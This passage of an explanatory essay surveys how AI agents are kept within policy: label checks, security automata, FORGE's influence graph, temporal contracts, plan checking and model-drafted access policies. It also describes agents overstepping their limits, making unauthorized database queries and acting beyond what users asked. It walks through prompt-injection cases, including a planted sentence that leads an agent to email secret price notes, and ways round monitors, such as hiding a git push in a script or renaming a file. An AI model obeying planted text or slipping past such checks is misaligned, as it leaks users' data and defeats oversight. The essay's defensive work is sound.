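| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic, with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
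| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, though FIDES completed slightly more tasks overall. An agent with label checks needs fewer approvals than one that asks about everything, but it completes fewer tasks than one that never asks.

On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use websites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. But the only tasks were commenting on a post and upvoting it, both of which an agent can do without reading untrusted text.

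Some approvals are harder than others, which a simple count doesn't show. Dana can approve an email just by reading it, but to endorse the vendor's offer, Dana has to judge whether anything in it could mislead the agent, even a sentence on page nine. If Dana gets this wrong, the program treats every later action based on the offer as trusted. The experiments avoided this problem by assuming that people would stop harmful actions.

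Prudentia doesn't offer declassification. Kolluri and colleagues reason that whether to share private data depends on the situation, which a person can judge better from a specific call than from a general request to release the data. Much the same is true of endorsement, since a document can be safe enough to summarise but not to determine a payment.

### When the user says to obey a document

Randori failed twice, both times on the same task. The user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment described in it, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's original evaluation had a failure of the same kind, which CaMeL's developers considered outside the range of attacks it was meant to stop. When Randori couldn't endorse data, it blocked the false payment but couldn't make the legitimate one either.

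The accurate file and the false one come from the same place and have the same label, and the user's request is the same in both cases. A rule that uses only labels therefore has to allow both payments or block both.

More precise labels help if the two files have different origins. If an outsider altered the vendor's file, a digital signature would let the program label the genuine file as trusted and the altered one as untrusted. Costa and colleagues suggest something similar for email, where mail servers can authenticate the sender's address. But if the vendor writes a false bill, the signature is still valid, so the program would label the bill as trusted.

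The firm then needs facts that aren't in the label. Code can compare the amount with the purchase order and the bank account with the one on record, or Dana can approve the exact payment. If the vendor's text has made a summary too flattering, code has no such record to check it against. The firm could require the body of every email to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't summarise anything a vendor had written.

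## Rules that depend on earlier events

Rules about approvals, scans and running totals depend on the order or number of events. For example, a rule may require a manager to approve an email before the agent sends it, or a security scan to run after the last change to a program. A checker that considers each call in isolation can't apply such rules. Labels don't supply the missing information, because they record only where a piece of data came from and who may read it. InfoQ (2026) reports that the limits teams want to place on agents tend to depend on earlier events in this way.

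An agent can break a rule that depends on earlier events even if each of its calls is allowed on its own. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find free meeting times in the calendar. The assistant also has standing permission to search email and send messages. It reads the calendar, searches the user's email for background, infers a conflict and messages a colleague to reschedule. Ordinary permission checks allow every step, but the user asked only for free times.

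Zhang and colleagues call this authorization drift. Their checker gives each step at most the authority of the accepted step it builds on, starting from the user's original grant. In a test of 1,248 workflows, it blocked all 1,008 that it should have, while the best simpler checker missed 509. They designed these tests around known patterns of drift, so their results on plans written by a language model are more informative. On those plans, the checker caught 92.8% of violations and the best alternative caught 68.8%. The prototype blocks any step that builds on more than one earlier step, so Dana probably couldn't use it to compare two vendors' offers.

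### Security automata

A checker needs memory to apply rules about the order of events, but often very little. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes such checkers as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, at least one starting state, and transitions that give the next state from the current state and an event. If the current state has no transition for an event, the monitor stops the program before the event happens.

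Schneider's example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. A similar automaton for the document agent could forbid email to outsiders after the agent has opened the price notes:

```
               opens the price notes
  [UNREAD] ----------------------------> [READ]
   loops on any other call                loops on any call

except an outside email
```

The automaton starts in UNREAD, where the agent may email the vendor any number of times. When the agent opens the notes, the automaton moves to READ. That state has no transition for an outside email, so the monitor blocks every such email from then on. The firm's program was keeping the state of an automaton like this one by hand when it passed `context.opened_price_notes` to Cedar. A limit of 20 emails a day works the same way, with one state for each number of emails sent so far.

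Dogwood, the newer policy language in Amazon's service for agents, keeps a record of earlier events so that the firm doesn't have to. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes it as compatible with Cedar, so existing Cedar policies still work and a forbid still overrides a permit. A Dogwood rule can refer only to events in the same policy session.

That boundary suits approvals, which should expire, but it is riskier for secrets. If the agent saved a summary of the price notes to a file yesterday, today's session still starts in UNREAD, and the automaton allows an outside email that contains the summary. To block that email, the firm would also need a label on the saved file.

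### What stopping an agent can't achieve

Some rules are beyond any monitor whose only power is to stop a program. Such a monitor has only the events so far and can't consult the future. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many events, and nothing the program would have done later can change that. The rules it can enforce are therefore safety properties, which require that nothing bad happens. If *G* is the set of acceptable runs, *G* is a safety property when

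*r* ∉ *G* ⟹ *r* has a finite beginning *b* such that *bt* ∉ *G* for every continuation *t*

The rule "no outside email after opening the notes" passes this test. Once a forbidden email is sent, no later action can undo the violation, so the monitor has to block the email before it goes out.

A monitor cannot enforce the rule "Dana eventually gets the summary" by stopping the agent. However long the agent has gone without sending the summary, it could still send it next, so there is no point at which the monitor could reject the run. Stopping the agent before it sends the summary would only guarantee that Dana never gets it. This rule is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens.

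Adding a deadline to "Dana gets the summary" makes it a safety property. If the rule is "Dana gets the summary within ten minutes" and ten minutes pass without it, nothing that happens later can satisfy the rule. A monitor can then report the failure, but it couldn't have prevented it, because it can't stop time or write the summary. Schneider therefore states only that every rule a monitor can enforce is a safety property, and notes that some safety properties can't be enforced this way.

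Schneider also shows that information flow is not a safety property. Whether an email reveals the firm's top price depends partly on what the agent would have sent if the price had been different, and a monitor observes only one run. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule that implies secrecy, such as the one in the diagram, but that rule also blocks some harmless emails.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, analyse more powerful monitors that can stop a program, suppress one action and let the program continue, or insert an action of their own. Most checkers for agents already suppress actions when they block a call and return an error message. Inserting actions allows a monitor to enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. If the firm wants a copy of every email to a vendor in its archive, the monitor can file the copy itself. This works because fixed code can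 produce the missing action. It wouldn't work for a rule that requires a good summary of the vendor's offer, because fixed code can't write one.

### A graph instead of a single state

Using a single state is awkward when several agents work at once. Suppose one agent opens the price notes at 10:00, and another agent, which has received nothing from the first, emails the vendor at 10:01. A shared log would list the email after the opening of the notes, although the notes could not have influenced the email.

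FORGE, the system built by Palumbo and colleagues, records influence instead of clock order. Its event graph has a node for each message, tool call and tool result. The edges follow a happens-before relation, an idea that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced for networks of computers in 1978. One event happens before another in three basic cases:

- The same agent, user or tool produced them in that order.
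- An agent received a message before it produced the later event.
- A tool call led to a result, or an agent read that result before it acted.

The relation also holds across chains of such steps. Like FIDES, FORGE assumes that a model's reply depends on every message the model received. This assumption can add unnecessary edges that block harmless emails, but leaving out a real dependency can let a leak go undetected.

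In the attack on Dana's agent, the graph contains these events:

| Event | What happens | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana asks for a summary of the offer | – |
| 2 | The agent calls `read_file` on the offer | 1 |
| 3 | The file store returns the offer, including the planted sentence | 2 |
| 4 | The agent calls `read_file` on the price notes | 1–3 |
| 5 | The file store returns the notes | 4 |
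| 6 | The agent proposes an email to an outside address | 1–5 |

Before event 6 takes effect, FORGE holds the call and collects facts about it. Some facts describe events, for example that event 6 is an outside email. Others give the edges of the graph, or information from the firm's records, such as which files are secret. The policy engine waits until it has received everything that happened before event 6. Then it evaluates the rules, which in simplified notation could be:

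```
tainted(E) :- untrusted_source(E).
tainted(E) :- depends_on(E, F), tainted(F).

secret(E)  :- secret_source(E).
secret(E)  :- depends_on(E, F), secret(F).

deny(A)    :- outside_email(A), tainted(A), secret(A).
```

In Datalog, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The firm's records mark event 3 as an untrusted source and event 5 as a secret one. Event 6 depends on both, so the engine derives `tainted(6)` and `secret(6)`, and from these `deny(6)`. A denial overrides any permission, so FORGE blocks the email.

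The `tainted` and `secret` rules refer to themselves, so they follow influence through any number of steps. If Dana's agent had passed the notes to a second agent and that agent had proposed the email, the same five lines would have blocked the email.

The policy is less strict than the two-state automaton. Before the agent opens the notes, it may read the offer and email the vendor about a delivery date, because the email is tainted but not secret. Like Kolluri and colleagues' rule for tools that send data out, the policy also lets the agent email an outsider about the notes if it has read nothing untrusted, so it doesn't prevent an email to the wrong address. Nor does it block the €48,000 email to Sam in the warehouse, since Sam isn't an outsider.

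### Scan before publishing

Palumbo and colleagues applied FORGE to a coding agent, GitHub's Copilot Chat, which can edit files and publish code with the command `git push`. Their policy requires every edit to pass a security scan before the agent publishes it. A scan counts for an edit only if the edit precedes the scan in the graph. The agent therefore can't scan a clean project, add faulty code and then publish it using the old result.

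In a demonstration, a user asked an agent for a search function. The agent's code passed the ordinary tests but let outsiders run their own database commands. When the agent tried to publish the code, FORGE blocked the command and returned an instruction to run the scanner. The scanner found the flaw, the agent rewrote the code, and FORGE allowed the next attempt after new scans had passed. Another rule blocks further editing once 1,000 lines of changes await a scan, so that the agent finds problems while they are still easy to fix.

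The gate depends on the scanner, which can miss flaws. The gate detects publishing by looking for the text `git push` in a shell command, so an agent could presumably get past it by putting the command in a script.

### Approval in this session

Another experiment used MALADE, a system in which five agents assess whether a type of drug causes a health problem. Under the policy, the agent that queries the US drug regulator's database needs prior approval in the same session, and the user must have the right role.

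Palumbo and colleagues ran three medical questions five times each with GPT-4.1. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorized database queries and broke the rule in all 15 runs. With FORGE, no unauthorized query went through, and the system still answered correctly in every run. The mean time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds because the agent had to obtain approval and repeat each blocked query.

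In this test, the agent had to get approval by calling a tool, repeatedly if necessary. The experiment therefore shows that FORGE can enforce an order of steps, but not that anyone made a sensible decision to approve. Fifteen runs on three questions are also too few to reveal rare failures.

The email test with classified files, in which FORGE stopped the leaks that a written warning had failed to prevent, was smaller still, but it is more useful for comparing policies. One policy followed military clearance rules. The agent never found the top-secret merger plans when it had "secret" clearance. When it had "top secret" clearance, it could read them, but FORGE blocked all nine attempts to email outsiders. Under that policy, an agent with top-secret clearance can't email anyone with a lower clearance, even if the message contains nothing secret. The policy from the example above allowed all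 reads and blocked six emails that combined secret data with untrusted influence. It interferes less with ordinary work, but it relies on the graph being complete.

### How a refusal can rescue a task

FORGE raised average success on τ²-Bench's customer-service tasks. Palumbo and colleagues ran each task with each model four times with FORGE and four times without. They also separated the pairs of task and model in which FORGE had blocked something from the rest.

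| Cases | Number | Success without FORGE | Success with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, at least one blocked call | 33 | 38.6% | 69.7% |
| Airline, no blocked call | 117 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Retail, at least one blocked call | 72 | 74.0% | 82.3% |
| Retail, no blocked call | 270 | 89.5% | 88.8% |

The gains appear only where FORGE intervened, which is good evidence that the refusals caused them. Cases were selected by the mistakes agents made with FORGE, which should, if anything, make FORGE look worse. The benefit varied by model. In the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

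Refusing a call before it runs helps because the agent can still correct the mistake. FORGE blocked 22 calls that would have added a suitcase the customer didn't request, making the booking wrong and failing the task. The agent then received the reason and could try the booking again without the suitcase. Of the 68 airline runs with a blocked call, 52 still succeeded.

This works only if the agent has a permitted way to finish. The customer-service rules matched the benchmark's definition of a correct result, so a call they blocked was usually the agent's mistake. Under the stricter of FORGE's two AgentDojo policies, agents completed the task in only 10 of the 287 harmless runs in which FORGE refused something. Many of those refusals probably blocked a step the task needed.

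The benchmark can also miss violations, because it mostly grades the final contents of the database. Palumbo and colleagues found 17 retail runs without FORGE in which the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of those runs received full marks.

In another demonstration, a manager's assistant asked an employee's private assistant when the employee was free. The first answer mentioned doctor's appointments and stress, and a rule that calls a language model to check for such reasons rejected it. FORGE then had the assistant rewrite the answer using only the rejected text and the objection, without access to the private conversations. The new answer listed only free and busy times. Removing access to the source material makes it hard for a retry to reveal more than the first attempt did. The rule still relies on a model, though, so a cleverly worded answer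 might get past it.

### Two policies on AgentDojo

FORGE can enforce different policies on the same agent, so researchers can compare them directly. Palumbo and colleagues tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo, running 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks five times in each setting. In the four settings below, the program also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple prompt-based defence.

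| Added protection | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model selects the permitted tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE's provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The FIDES policy blocks consequential calls once untrusted text is in the conversation. The provenance policy instead checks where each of a call's arguments came from. If Dana asks the agent to read the offer and email a summary to Sam, it can allow the email because Sam's address came from Dana or the firm's records. The policy also checks that the user asked for this type of action.

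Some requests identify a target only indirectly, such as "delete the largest file". For this request, the policy finds the largest file in the listing and compares it with the agent's choice. In an early version, the agent could delete the right file, list the files again, and then delete the next-largest. The policy now refuses a deletion if any listing the agent has read shows a different file as the largest.

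These rules concern where data goes more than what it contains. If Dana asked the agent to email the vendor a question, a planted sentence might still get the price notes into that email, because Dana requested the email and supplied the address.

The difference in completed tasks overstates the advantage over the full FIDES system, because the test applied the FIDES policy to AgentDojo's basic agent. The test did not include the hidden variables that helped FIDES complete more tasks in Costa and colleagues' tests.

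AgentDojo counts certain attacks as successful when the agent attempts a call, even if FORGE blocks it. Excluding those attacks, 12 of 4,745 attacks succeeded under the FIDES policy and 10 under the provenance policy. In all 22 successful attacks, the attacker wanted the agent's final answer to recommend a particular hotel, which requires no tool call.

This is FORGE's most solid security test because it ran nearly 5,000 attacks per setting, but it used an old model, GPT-4o, and a fixed set of attacks. Current models resist most of AgentDojo's attacks on their own, so the provenance policy would prevent fewer of them today. A firm would still have to decide whether protection against new attacks is worth completing fewer tasks.

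### What FORGE has to assume

FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies never runs, as long as every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts correctly describe the events and their dependencies. Both conditions depend on the code that Palumbo and colleagues add to the agent's program where it calls models, tools and common web libraries.

FORGE neither blocks nor records anything outside those points. For example, an agent's code could open a raw network connection or communicate directly with another program. In the AgentDojo setup, FORGE also doesn't check the model's final answer to the user, as the hotel recommendations show. If a function starts several tasks at once and one of them sends a message before FORGE has recorded it, the monitor may base its decision on an incomplete graph.

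The checks are fast. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds measured at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's program. The delays users notice come from the extra model calls after a refusal. In the classified-files test, mean time rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds, depending on the policy.

### Contracts with unfinished business

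FORGE's rules can require that something happened before an action, but not that something follow it. The temporal contracts that Xiao and colleagues published in September 2026 can express both. Their system, ContrAgent, uses a logic with operators for time, including G for "always", F for "eventually" and X for "at the next action". A rule that the agent must file a copy of every email to a vendor becomes

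G(email_vendor → F file_copy)

The system treats each contract as an automaton that reads the agent's actions one at a time. It distinguishes a contract that the agent has permanently broken from one with an obligation still pending. After Dana's agent emails the vendor, the contract is pending until the agent files the copy. At the end of the session, the system reminds the agent of any pending obligations and records a failure if the agent still doesn't meet them.

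Schneider's limit still applies, because the reminder doesn't force the agent to act. The firm could write the stricter rule G(email_vendor → X file_copy), which makes filing the copy the only permitted action immediately after emailing the vendor. The monitor can then block any other action, but the agent can still end the session without filing the copy.

Xiao and colleagues tested the contracts on SOPBench, which simulates seven services, such as a bank and a library, with written procedures. The procedures allow only some of the tasks. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025.

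| Protection | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Another model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| Temporal contracts | 90% | 98% |

With written instructions, the agent refused too many permitted tasks, and the problem grew with the number of rules. When a task had ten or more rules, the agent completed only 18% of the permitted tasks. With a weaker model, instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while the contracts still blocked 98%. The weaker model also reduced the share of permitted tasks completed under the contracts from 90% to 68%, since a checker can't make an agent more capable.

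The contracts came from the same procedures that the benchmark uses for scoring, so the test shows what exact rules achieve when a firm already has them. ContrAgent is also weaker than FORGE at tracing influence. It recognises untrusted data by looking for the same value in a tool's output, so it misses data that the model has rewritten. In exchange, the computation needed to check a call doesn't grow with the length of the session.

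### Checking the whole plan in advance

If the agent writes its plan before it acts, a checker can examine steps that haven't happened yet. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add such a check to CaMeL, whose planning model writes a complete Python program from the user's request:

1. The system converts the program into a finite set of states and transitions. It follows both branches of every condition and allows every loop to continue or end at any point.
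2. It marks each state with the tool called there, the origin of the arguments and the tools called earlier on that path.
3. A model checker, which is a program that examines every possible path, tests the plan against the rules.
4. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path as a counterexample. The planning model receives a description of it and revises the plan.
5. CaMeL runs the plan only after it has passed, and still applies its own checks at each call.

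Because the checker examines complete paths, it can test liveness. Suppose the firm lets Dana's agent open purchase requests, and every request must end in submission or cancellation. The rule is

AG(open_request ⇒ AF(submit_request ∨ cancel_request))

where A means "on every path". The system rejects a plan in which one branch leaves the request open, before the agent has called any tool. A monitor at run time would discover the omission only when the session ended.

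Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven rules for an agent that investigates security alerts. One required a person's approval before the agent disconnected a computer, and another required every incident ticket to end in resolution or escalation. They altered a safe plan in seven ways, each breaking one rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven violations, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the comparison confirms the design but doesn't measure how often real plans contain such errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote four more unsafe plans when given sufficiently careless requests, and CaMeLoT caught all four while CaMeL caught none.

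Checking a plan before it runs can't fully replace CaMeL's checks at run time. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts that don't exist yet when the model writes the plan, such as who can read a shared file when the plan runs. CaMeLoT also treats uncertain data as untrusted, so it may reject some safe plans.

CaMeLoT's liveness guarantee covers only the plan, so a purchase request can still be left open. CaMeL may stop an approved plan after the agent has opened the request but before submitting it. The submission tool may also fail, and the guarantee doesn't cover this because CaMeLoT doesn't model what happens inside a tool. To make sure no request stays open, the firm still needs a check outside the agent, such as a daily job that lists unfinished requests and sends them to a buyer.

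## Whether the policy says what was meant

A checker can apply a rule correctly and still give the wrong result if the rule isn't what the firm meant. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) translated 714 sentences about access to health records, course registration and a conference system into a policy for NIST's Policy Machine, an authorization engine. The engine gave the expected answer to all 390 test requests. But it can't check conditions such as "until registration closes", so 98 of the 715 permissions applied at all times, which gave more access than the text allowed. The test couldn't reveal this because the expected answers came from the translated policy, not the original sentences. Habib and colleagues recommend leaving conditional permissions out of the engine and having the application check them.

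*PolicyBank* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch a policy gap. It exists when the written policy and the policy the organisation needs differ on at least one action in at least one situation. An engine has only the written policy, so it can't detect the gap.

### One sentence, many policies

Suppose the firm's rule is "do not email confidential material to outsiders". An employee would understand it, but code needs answers to questions that the sentence leaves open:

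| Question | A possible answer | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who is an outsider? | Anyone not in the staff directory | Lee is in the directory but also works for the vendor |
| Who labels the material? | Whoever saves the file | People forget, or mark everything confidential to be safe |
| Does a summary count? | Yes, it takes the labels of every file the agent has read | After opening the price notes, the agent can't ask the vendor about a delivery date |
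| What if a label is missing? | Treat the file as confidential | The vendor's own offer has no label, so the agent can't quote it back to the vendor |
| What counts as emailing? | Any call to `send_email` | A calendar invitation also delivers text to outsiders |

Even if each question has only two possible answers, there are 32 policies, and the sentence doesn't specify which one the firm wants. A missing label is the easiest case to overlook, because a policy can work for months before anyone saves a file without one.

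The sentence may not even be what the firm wants. A draft contract is confidential, but the vendor, an outsider, has to receive it. Staff make that exception without thinking, but the code will block the contract until somebody writes the exception down.

### How models draft policies

The people who know a firm's rules often can't write Rego or Cedar, so researchers use models to translate the rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that existing systems typically leave this translation to a model call that nobody validates. Several systems published in 2026 add checks.

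Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, describe a system from March that works in five steps:

1. A model decides whether a sentence states an access rule, and splits it if it states several.
2. The model extracts the decision, the person, the action, the resource, and any condition or purpose.
3. Code compares these with the organisation's list of valid values.
4. The model writes the rule in Rego.
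5. Code checks the style, compiles the rule and runs automatically generated tests.

The system was tested on 485 statements from ACRE, a research collection of written access rules. It accepted 389 of them, and 371 of the resulting policies compiled. Of the policies that compiled, 82.2% allowed a test request they should allow, and 98.9% refused one they should refuse.

The 98.9% is weaker evidence than it looks because the policies refuse by default, and a policy that never allowed anything would pass every refusal test. The tests also come from the same extraction as the code. If the model drops "assigned" from "the assigned nurse may view the record", the code and its tests can both be wrong in the same way. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to generate the tests separately for this reason.

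*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, September 2026) compared a similar pipeline with a single prompt to the same Claude model. On 372 ACRE statements, the pipeline produced a correct policy for 50.3% and the single prompt for 15.3%. Much of the gap arose because the single prompt produced code for only 77 statements, so a better prompt might close part of it. On those 77, the pipeline got 90.9% right and the single prompt 74.0%. "Correct" again meant that the code compiled and passed its style check and tests, which doesn't prove that it matched the intent.

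The more useful result is a list of errors that compile without complaint:

- The code for a prohibition refuses by default but contains no rule that denies anything. If a colleague later adds a broad permission, the forbidden action goes through.
- The code leaves out a qualifier such as "for their team".
- The code replaces one person with a role, so "the assigned nurse" becomes any nurse.
- The code leaves out Rego's `default` line, and some programs treat the missing answer as permission.

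The single prompt left out the denying rule for 5 of 8 prohibitions, and the ownership condition in 3 of 5 rules about people's own records. The pipeline made one such error with prohibitions and none with ownership. Its ordinary code searches the original sentence for phrases such as "their own records" and reports an error if the Rego has no matching condition. These samples are tiny, but the technique takes little compute and is easy to copy.

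### The errors that passed

Habib and colleagues compared each rule with its source sentence. In their system, from November 2026, a model fills in a fixed form for each sentence, and a compiler that uses no model turns the forms into a policy. Code then translates each rule back into an English sentence, and a separate model call judges whether the original sentence states that rule. Five fixed checks look for errors that the judge would miss. People review whatever the system flags.

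The rules matched the meaning of 95.7% of the 714 sentences, which left 31 errors. The check flagged 75 sentences, including 26 of the errors. Of the five incorrect rules it missed, three omitted a condition, one named the wrong object, and one came from a list item whose permission appeared only in an earlier sentence.

The check is less safe than catching 26 of 31 errors suggests, because it missed three of the four lost conditions, and a lost condition can give people access they shouldn't have. The judge probably counts "students may register" as close enough to "students may register until Friday". The most common error was recording a permission or duty merely as one thing containing another. The check caught 17 of the 18 cases, but a missing permission usually just makes the system refuse too much, and somebody complains.

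Policies can also be too strict. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* reports a pipeline that translated an 88-rule policy for medical-records agents into Cedar. Other researchers had coded 23 of the rules by hand. On recordings of ordinary tasks, the generated policies blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent tried to change a record. Many of those runs broke a rule, such as the one requiring confirmation before a change. But a policy that banned all changes would have blocked all 259, and the evaluation didn't measure whether agents could still do their work. According to the paper, developers switch off protections that are too strict.

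Tests that somebody else writes can catch some of these mistakes. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends independently written scenarios and mutation tests, in which a tester damages a rule to see whether any test fails. If the firm deletes its rule about contractors and every test still passes, no test covers Lee.

### Drafting for review and deciding during the task

Mistakes in a policy that a model writes during a task take effect immediately, because the firm has no time to test and debate the policy first, as it can with a draft submitted for review.

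OpenShell has an optional feature that lets an agent request a policy change while it works. According to NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, when OpenShell refuses a network request, the agent can draft a narrow new rule, which a developer approves or rejects from outside the sandbox. The approval applies to the structured rule, and the agent's explanation, which the vendor's text may have influenced, is only supporting context.

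*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that can work without any approval. A model writes a new policy for every request. It receives the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and information that the developer trusts, such as file names and staff email addresses. It doesn't read emails or documents, so text planted in them can't change the policy. For each tool, the model decides whether the agent may use it, sets conditions on the arguments, and gives a reason in English. Fixed code then checks every action against the policy.

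In their example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy forbids deleting email and allows sending it only if the sender is Alice, the address contains "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent".

The policy is much narrower than general permission to use email, but it isn't quite what Alice meant. It blocks a reply titled "Re: server down". The stated reason is that recipients must be on the list of work addresses, but the code accepts any address containing the right text, including `eve@work.com.attacker.example`. That did no harm in the prototype, whose email stayed on one computer, but a user who approved the policy after reading only the reason would have missed the difference.

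The argument for such policies is that fixed rules have to suit every task. Dana sometimes needs to email a vendor, so a fixed rule must allow it even when the task is only to summarise an offer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that users can't list in advance every permission an agent may need. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's tests with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model, the agent completed an average of 12.0 of 20 tasks with Conseca, 14.0 with no policy, and none with a fixed policy that banned all changes. The tests give very little evidence about security because they used only one planted email, which asked the agent to forward security reports. Conseca stopped the agent from obeying it, except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

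An objection to this approach is that nothing proves the policy matches the user's intent. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that a policy is only as good as the model's understanding of the user and the task. Because the model isn't shown documents, it also judges poorly any request that depends on their contents, such as "do what my manager's email says". The developer has to choose carefully which information to trust. The prototype trusts file names, but a vendor can choose the name of the file it sends.

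*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes both Conseca and Progent as "deterministic enforcement of non-deterministic policies". Two identical requests from Dana could therefore get different rules. The paper also notes that Conseca judges actions one at a time, so an agent under an attacker's influence could combine permitted actions into a harmful sequence. For example, it could rename the price notes `offer.pdf` and then send the vendor `offer.pdf`.

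A system is even more exposed if the agent's own model writes its policy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a manipulated prompt could then cause the authorization process itself to grant more authority. It suggests showing the user a readable policy to approve, using templates approved in advance, or developing a formal meaning for requests in ordinary language. None of these yet comes with a guarantee. Templates seem the best choice for a firm with repetitive work, because somebody can review a template such as "summarise a document and email it to me" once and the firm can reuse it.

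### Asking a solver what changed

Whoever drafts a policy, a solver like the one in Progent can compare it with an earlier version. A program turns both policies into formulas and asks the solver for a request that satisfies

new(request) AND NOT old(request)

Any solution is a request that the new policy allows and the old one refuses.

Suppose the firm has two rules. People in purchasing may email anyone in the staff directory, and nobody may email a contractor. Four facts describe an email:

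- *p*: the sender works in purchasing
- *s*: the recipient is in the staff directory
- *c*: the recipient is a contractor
- *k*: the email has the label "confidential"

The old policy is

old = *p* ∧ *s* ∧ ¬*c*

Contractors now need delivery notices, so a model changes the prohibition to cover only confidential email:

new = *p* ∧ *s* ∧ ¬(*c* ∧ *k*)

The new policy allows a request only if *p* and *s* are true. When both are true, the old policy refuses only if *c* is true, and in that case the new policy allows the request only if *k* is false. The solver therefore returns *p*, *s* and *c* true and *k* false, which describes Dana emailing Lee something without a confidential label. The reverse query, old AND NOT new, has no solution because it would require *c* to be both false and true. This proves that the new policy still allows everything the old one did.

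Delivery notices fit the solver's answer, so the change does what the firm wanted. However, an unlabelled copy of the price notes also fits. A reviewer may notice this more easily in a concrete request than in the formula, but the solver can't determine whether the firm wants to allow that request.

A person could check all 16 combinations of these four facts by hand, but solvers also handle numbers, text and sets, which have far too many combinations to list. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (August 2026) introduced a checker of this kind for policies written in Common Expression Language (CEL). In one example, an agent rewrites a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 in production, and drops a pair of brackets. The checker exposes the mistake by returning a request for port 443 outside production. Google promises mathematical certainty, but the checker reports "inconclusive" when a possible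 problem depends on a custom function it has no model of, and it limits how deeply it searches nested data.

According to NVIDIA, OpenShell's policy prover either shows that the modelled permissions stay within the operator's boundary or identifies a concrete action that exceeds it. It also includes access gained through connected services, which a reviewer reading only the policy file could miss. People or models can use the result to review a proposed change, including one an agent drafted.

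These proofs are about formulas, so they are useful only if the formulas match how the engine interprets the policy. The Cedar project maintains a formal specification of the language in Lean and a differential testing framework, which runs many inputs through both the specification and the working engine and looks for different answers. This testing can't prove that the two always agree, but a discrepancy would have to go undetected through a very large number of comparisons.

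### A proof against the wrong target

Comparing versions doesn't help with a firm's first policy, because there is nothing to compare it with. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, therefore build a target before a model writes the policy. The model splits the written requirements into small conditions, and a reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves each one. From these, code calculates a floor, containing requests the policy must allow, and a ceiling, containing the most it may allow. Cedar's symbolic compiler, which translates policies into formulas for a solver, then checks that

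floor ⊆ requests the policy allows ⊆ ceiling

If the check fails, the model receives feedback on whether to tighten or loosen the policy, with an example request where possible, and tries again.

Vatsa and colleagues tested this on 200 requirements for which they had a correct policy. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the right requests in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model, GPT-6-Luna, wrote the policy directly. All 197 policies that AutoCedar finished passed their own checks, including 19 that were wrong. In 16 of those 19, the floor included requests that the correct policy refuses, so the policy was proved to grant access it shouldn't have. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the version in which people approve the conditions.

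The vocabulary can also be wrong. In one of their examples, a musician lets the members of a band download an album. If the system records only that a user has the role "band member", members of every band can download it. Later checks use the same vocabulary, so they can't reveal the mistake.

A proof also doesn't show that the firm's records are correct. The proof about *c* and *k* holds whether or not the directory lists Lee as a contractor. Most such proofs cover only one request at a time. The firm can prove that no single confidential email reaches a contractor, but this proof doesn't cover an agent that saves the notes under a new name without their label and then emails the copy.

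### Rules about meaning

Many written rules need no judgement when an agent acts. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) examined the requirements in three benchmarks and found that simple checks, such as validating arguments or requiring the user's confirmation, could enforce many of them. But a rule like "reveal nothing identifying" does need judgement. Suppose Dana wants the agent to ask the vendor to beat a rival's quotation without identifying the rival. Code can block the rival's name and address, but it would let through "the only other maker of this pump in Italy has offered €43,000". Whether that identifies the rival depends on what the vendor already knows, which isn't in the firm's records.

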